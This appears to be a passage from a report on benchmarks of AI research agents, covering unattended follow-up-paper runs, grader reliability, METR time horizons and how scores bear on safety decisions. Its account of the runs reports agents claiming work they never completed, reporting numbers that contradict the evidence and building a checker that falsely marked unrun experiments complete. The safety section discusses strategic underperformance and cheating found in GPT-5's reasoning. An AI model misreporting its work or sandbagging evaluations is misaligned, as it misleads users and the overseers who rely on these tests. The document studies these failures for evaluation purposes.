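|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
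| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

The zeros come partly from the rule that a submission must meet every condition. If a rubric had 20 independent conditions and an agent met each with a probability of 83.6%, the agent would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed the sufficiency gate on four of the 15 problems.

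Many submissions, 128 in all, also failed because required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. Only 83 missed the scientific targets. The remaining 52 might contain something useful, but a scientist would have to check them carefully. Across all the submissions, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

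### How the unattended runs went wrong

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that it had met a requirement. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The agent wrote a completion checker that copied its list from the launch program. The checker reported that all 41 items on its list were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The launch program and the checker shared an error, as a program and its tests did in the earlier discussion, but here the error concerned the plan of a whole project.

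In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full set, and it also did worse on all three materials used to test whether the method transferred. The agent honestly acknowledged the shortfall and wrote the paper. A scientist might do the same after exhausting the alternatives, but no deadline prevented the agent from trying other approaches first.

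An agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. But those runs were on different problems, so comparing them can't show what would happen if the same run continued for another day.

### Doubts about the zero

GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions and also came first. It read each submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three readings agreed it was. Repeated reading reduces random errors but not misunderstandings that recur. Because a submission had to meet every condition to pass, even a small error rate matters. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of conditions, only about 36% of flawless submissions would pass a 50-condition rubric.

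An expert could check for this by reviewing the judge's verdicts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in the same AI-written papers, reports that the judge gave a written justification and pointers to evidence for each one. Adding a second judge from another company would also show whether GPT-6 Astra's lead depends on the choice of judge.

Some of the targets may also be impossible to reach. The scientists thought their ideas were promising, but promising ideas don't always work. When one doesn't, even an excellent report explaining why will fail a rubric that requires an improvement. This is less of a concern for the exploratory problems, and it doesn't excuse false claims about work that was never done.

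### The same models on specified and open problems

Four of these models also attempted the corrected version of SciCode, with scientific background supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most main problems, followed by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The four models rank in the same order by share of conditions met in *Into the Unknown*. The rankings would match by chance one time in 24, so this is slight evidence of convergent validity. The match could also occur simply because some models are better at nearly everything.

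The success rates are very different, though. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92% of SciCode's main problems but produced no valid follow-up paper in 15 attempts. A laboratory could reasonably use the SciCode ranking to choose which agents to try first, but it would hand over far too much of a project if it relied on the score to decide how much to delegate.

Developers also report long pieces of work in which people stay involved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The research is on AI rather than physical simulation, and the report is better evidence that such systems can do specified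 work than that they can carry out independent projects.

When a report says that an agent built a simulation code over several days, readers also need to know who chose the equations, how often people corrected the agent, and what independent result they compared the finished program with. A program that matches an established code on standard cases may be very useful, but researchers working on a new problem would need another way to check the results.

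### Task length and the limits of measuring it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

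A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can work dependably for 27 hours. The usual calculation assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. The chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is then

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

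The assumption of a steady rise in difficulty also fits the data imperfectly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

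Measurement is getting harder, partly because of saturation. Once a model solves nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on the few long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. By March, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake in the statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

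New long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Judgement is also hard to grade automatically. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level.

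Scientific-code benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on such tasks may have been unusually quick. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. One reason it may not is that developers can train a model directly on tasks that a computer can grade.

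Data from inside companies suggest a large gap between benchmark results and performance on research work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026).

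These comparisons are rough because the tasks and models differ. Researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, which even a perfect agent would fail (an objection Naam discusses). The gap is still consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and with its finding that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

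### The missing comparison with scientists

None of the three research benchmarks reports how scientists performed under the same conditions as the agents. This omission is common; Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

People had done the original work behind *AInsteinBench* and *ReplicationBench*, which shows that most of the tasks are possible. But they had colleagues to consult and no six-hour limit. ReplicationBench rates its tasks from 1 (a few minutes for an expert) to 9 (several weeks), based on estimates rather than timed attempts. Thirteen tasks have a rating of 7 or higher, and a specialist probably couldn't finish those in six hours either. *Into the Unknown* has no earlier success to show that its tasks are possible.

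*MMSciCode* comes closest to a fair comparison between models and scientists. Specialists working without help solved only 60% of problems from their own disciplines, so scientists can score well below 100% on reasonable problems. Without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether an agent that scores 22% did worse than a postdoctoral researcher would in an afternoon, whether a model that scores 92% equals a scientist, or whether a failed task is hard or faulty. Comparisons between models tested under the same conditions are still valid.

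A useful baseline would give each problem to several specialists who did not write it, with the same instructions, tools and time as the agents. The evaluator would also have to count the specialists' failures. METR's human times average only successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

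For *Into the Unknown*, even a small trial would help. Two or three scientists could each write a follow-up paper, and the judge could grade it among the agents' papers. If the scientists also failed because of a missing timestamp, the rubric would need changing, but if they passed, the agents' zeros would be much stronger evidence that agents can't yet do this work.

### Using scores in safety decisions

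Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it can do dangerous research or speed up AI research. Low and high scores can both mislead, in different ways.

A low score can't show that a model lacks an ability, because the benchmark or the agent system may have lowered the score. The same models scored far higher on SciCode after its faulty tests and unclear wording were corrected, and GPT-5.4's score on *PDEAgent-Bench* fell from 46% to under 4% when it was run in one agent system.

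Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that the test would miss it 40% of the time. After the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%,

assuming that a model without the ability always fails. If the test missed the ability only 10% of the time, the figure would be 9%. Better prompts, suitable tools, larger budgets and an audit of the tests all make a failure more informative. Repeated attempts help too. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from rare responses, so the tasks were possible for the models but unlikely to succeed on any one try. For a risk that needs only one working program, the evaluator should look at pass@k.

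A model might also do badly on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a list of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. An outside evaluator can't easily review a model's reasoning or get such answers without the developer's cooperation.

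A high score on specified tasks doesn't show that a model can work alone, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SciCode and *Into the Unknown* show. This is only partly reassuring, because a person can choose the equations, notice wrong results and keep the project on course while the model writes the code. An expert with harmful intentions could therefore benefit from a model that has only the first ability in the table of claims. The evaluator has to decide whether the concern is an independent agent or a skilled person with an assistant, since a skilled person needs much less from the model.

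Some developers base thresholds on observed effects rather than benchmark scores. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. Anthropic says it may be about to reach the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

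Observed acceleration is closer to the concern than any set of coding problems, but waiting to observe it gives little warning. The evidence is also held inside the company, and METR had to publish its study of Anthropic with heavy redactions. Benchmarks can give outsiders earlier evidence if evaluators set the threshold score for closer investigation low enough to allow for abilities the test has missed.
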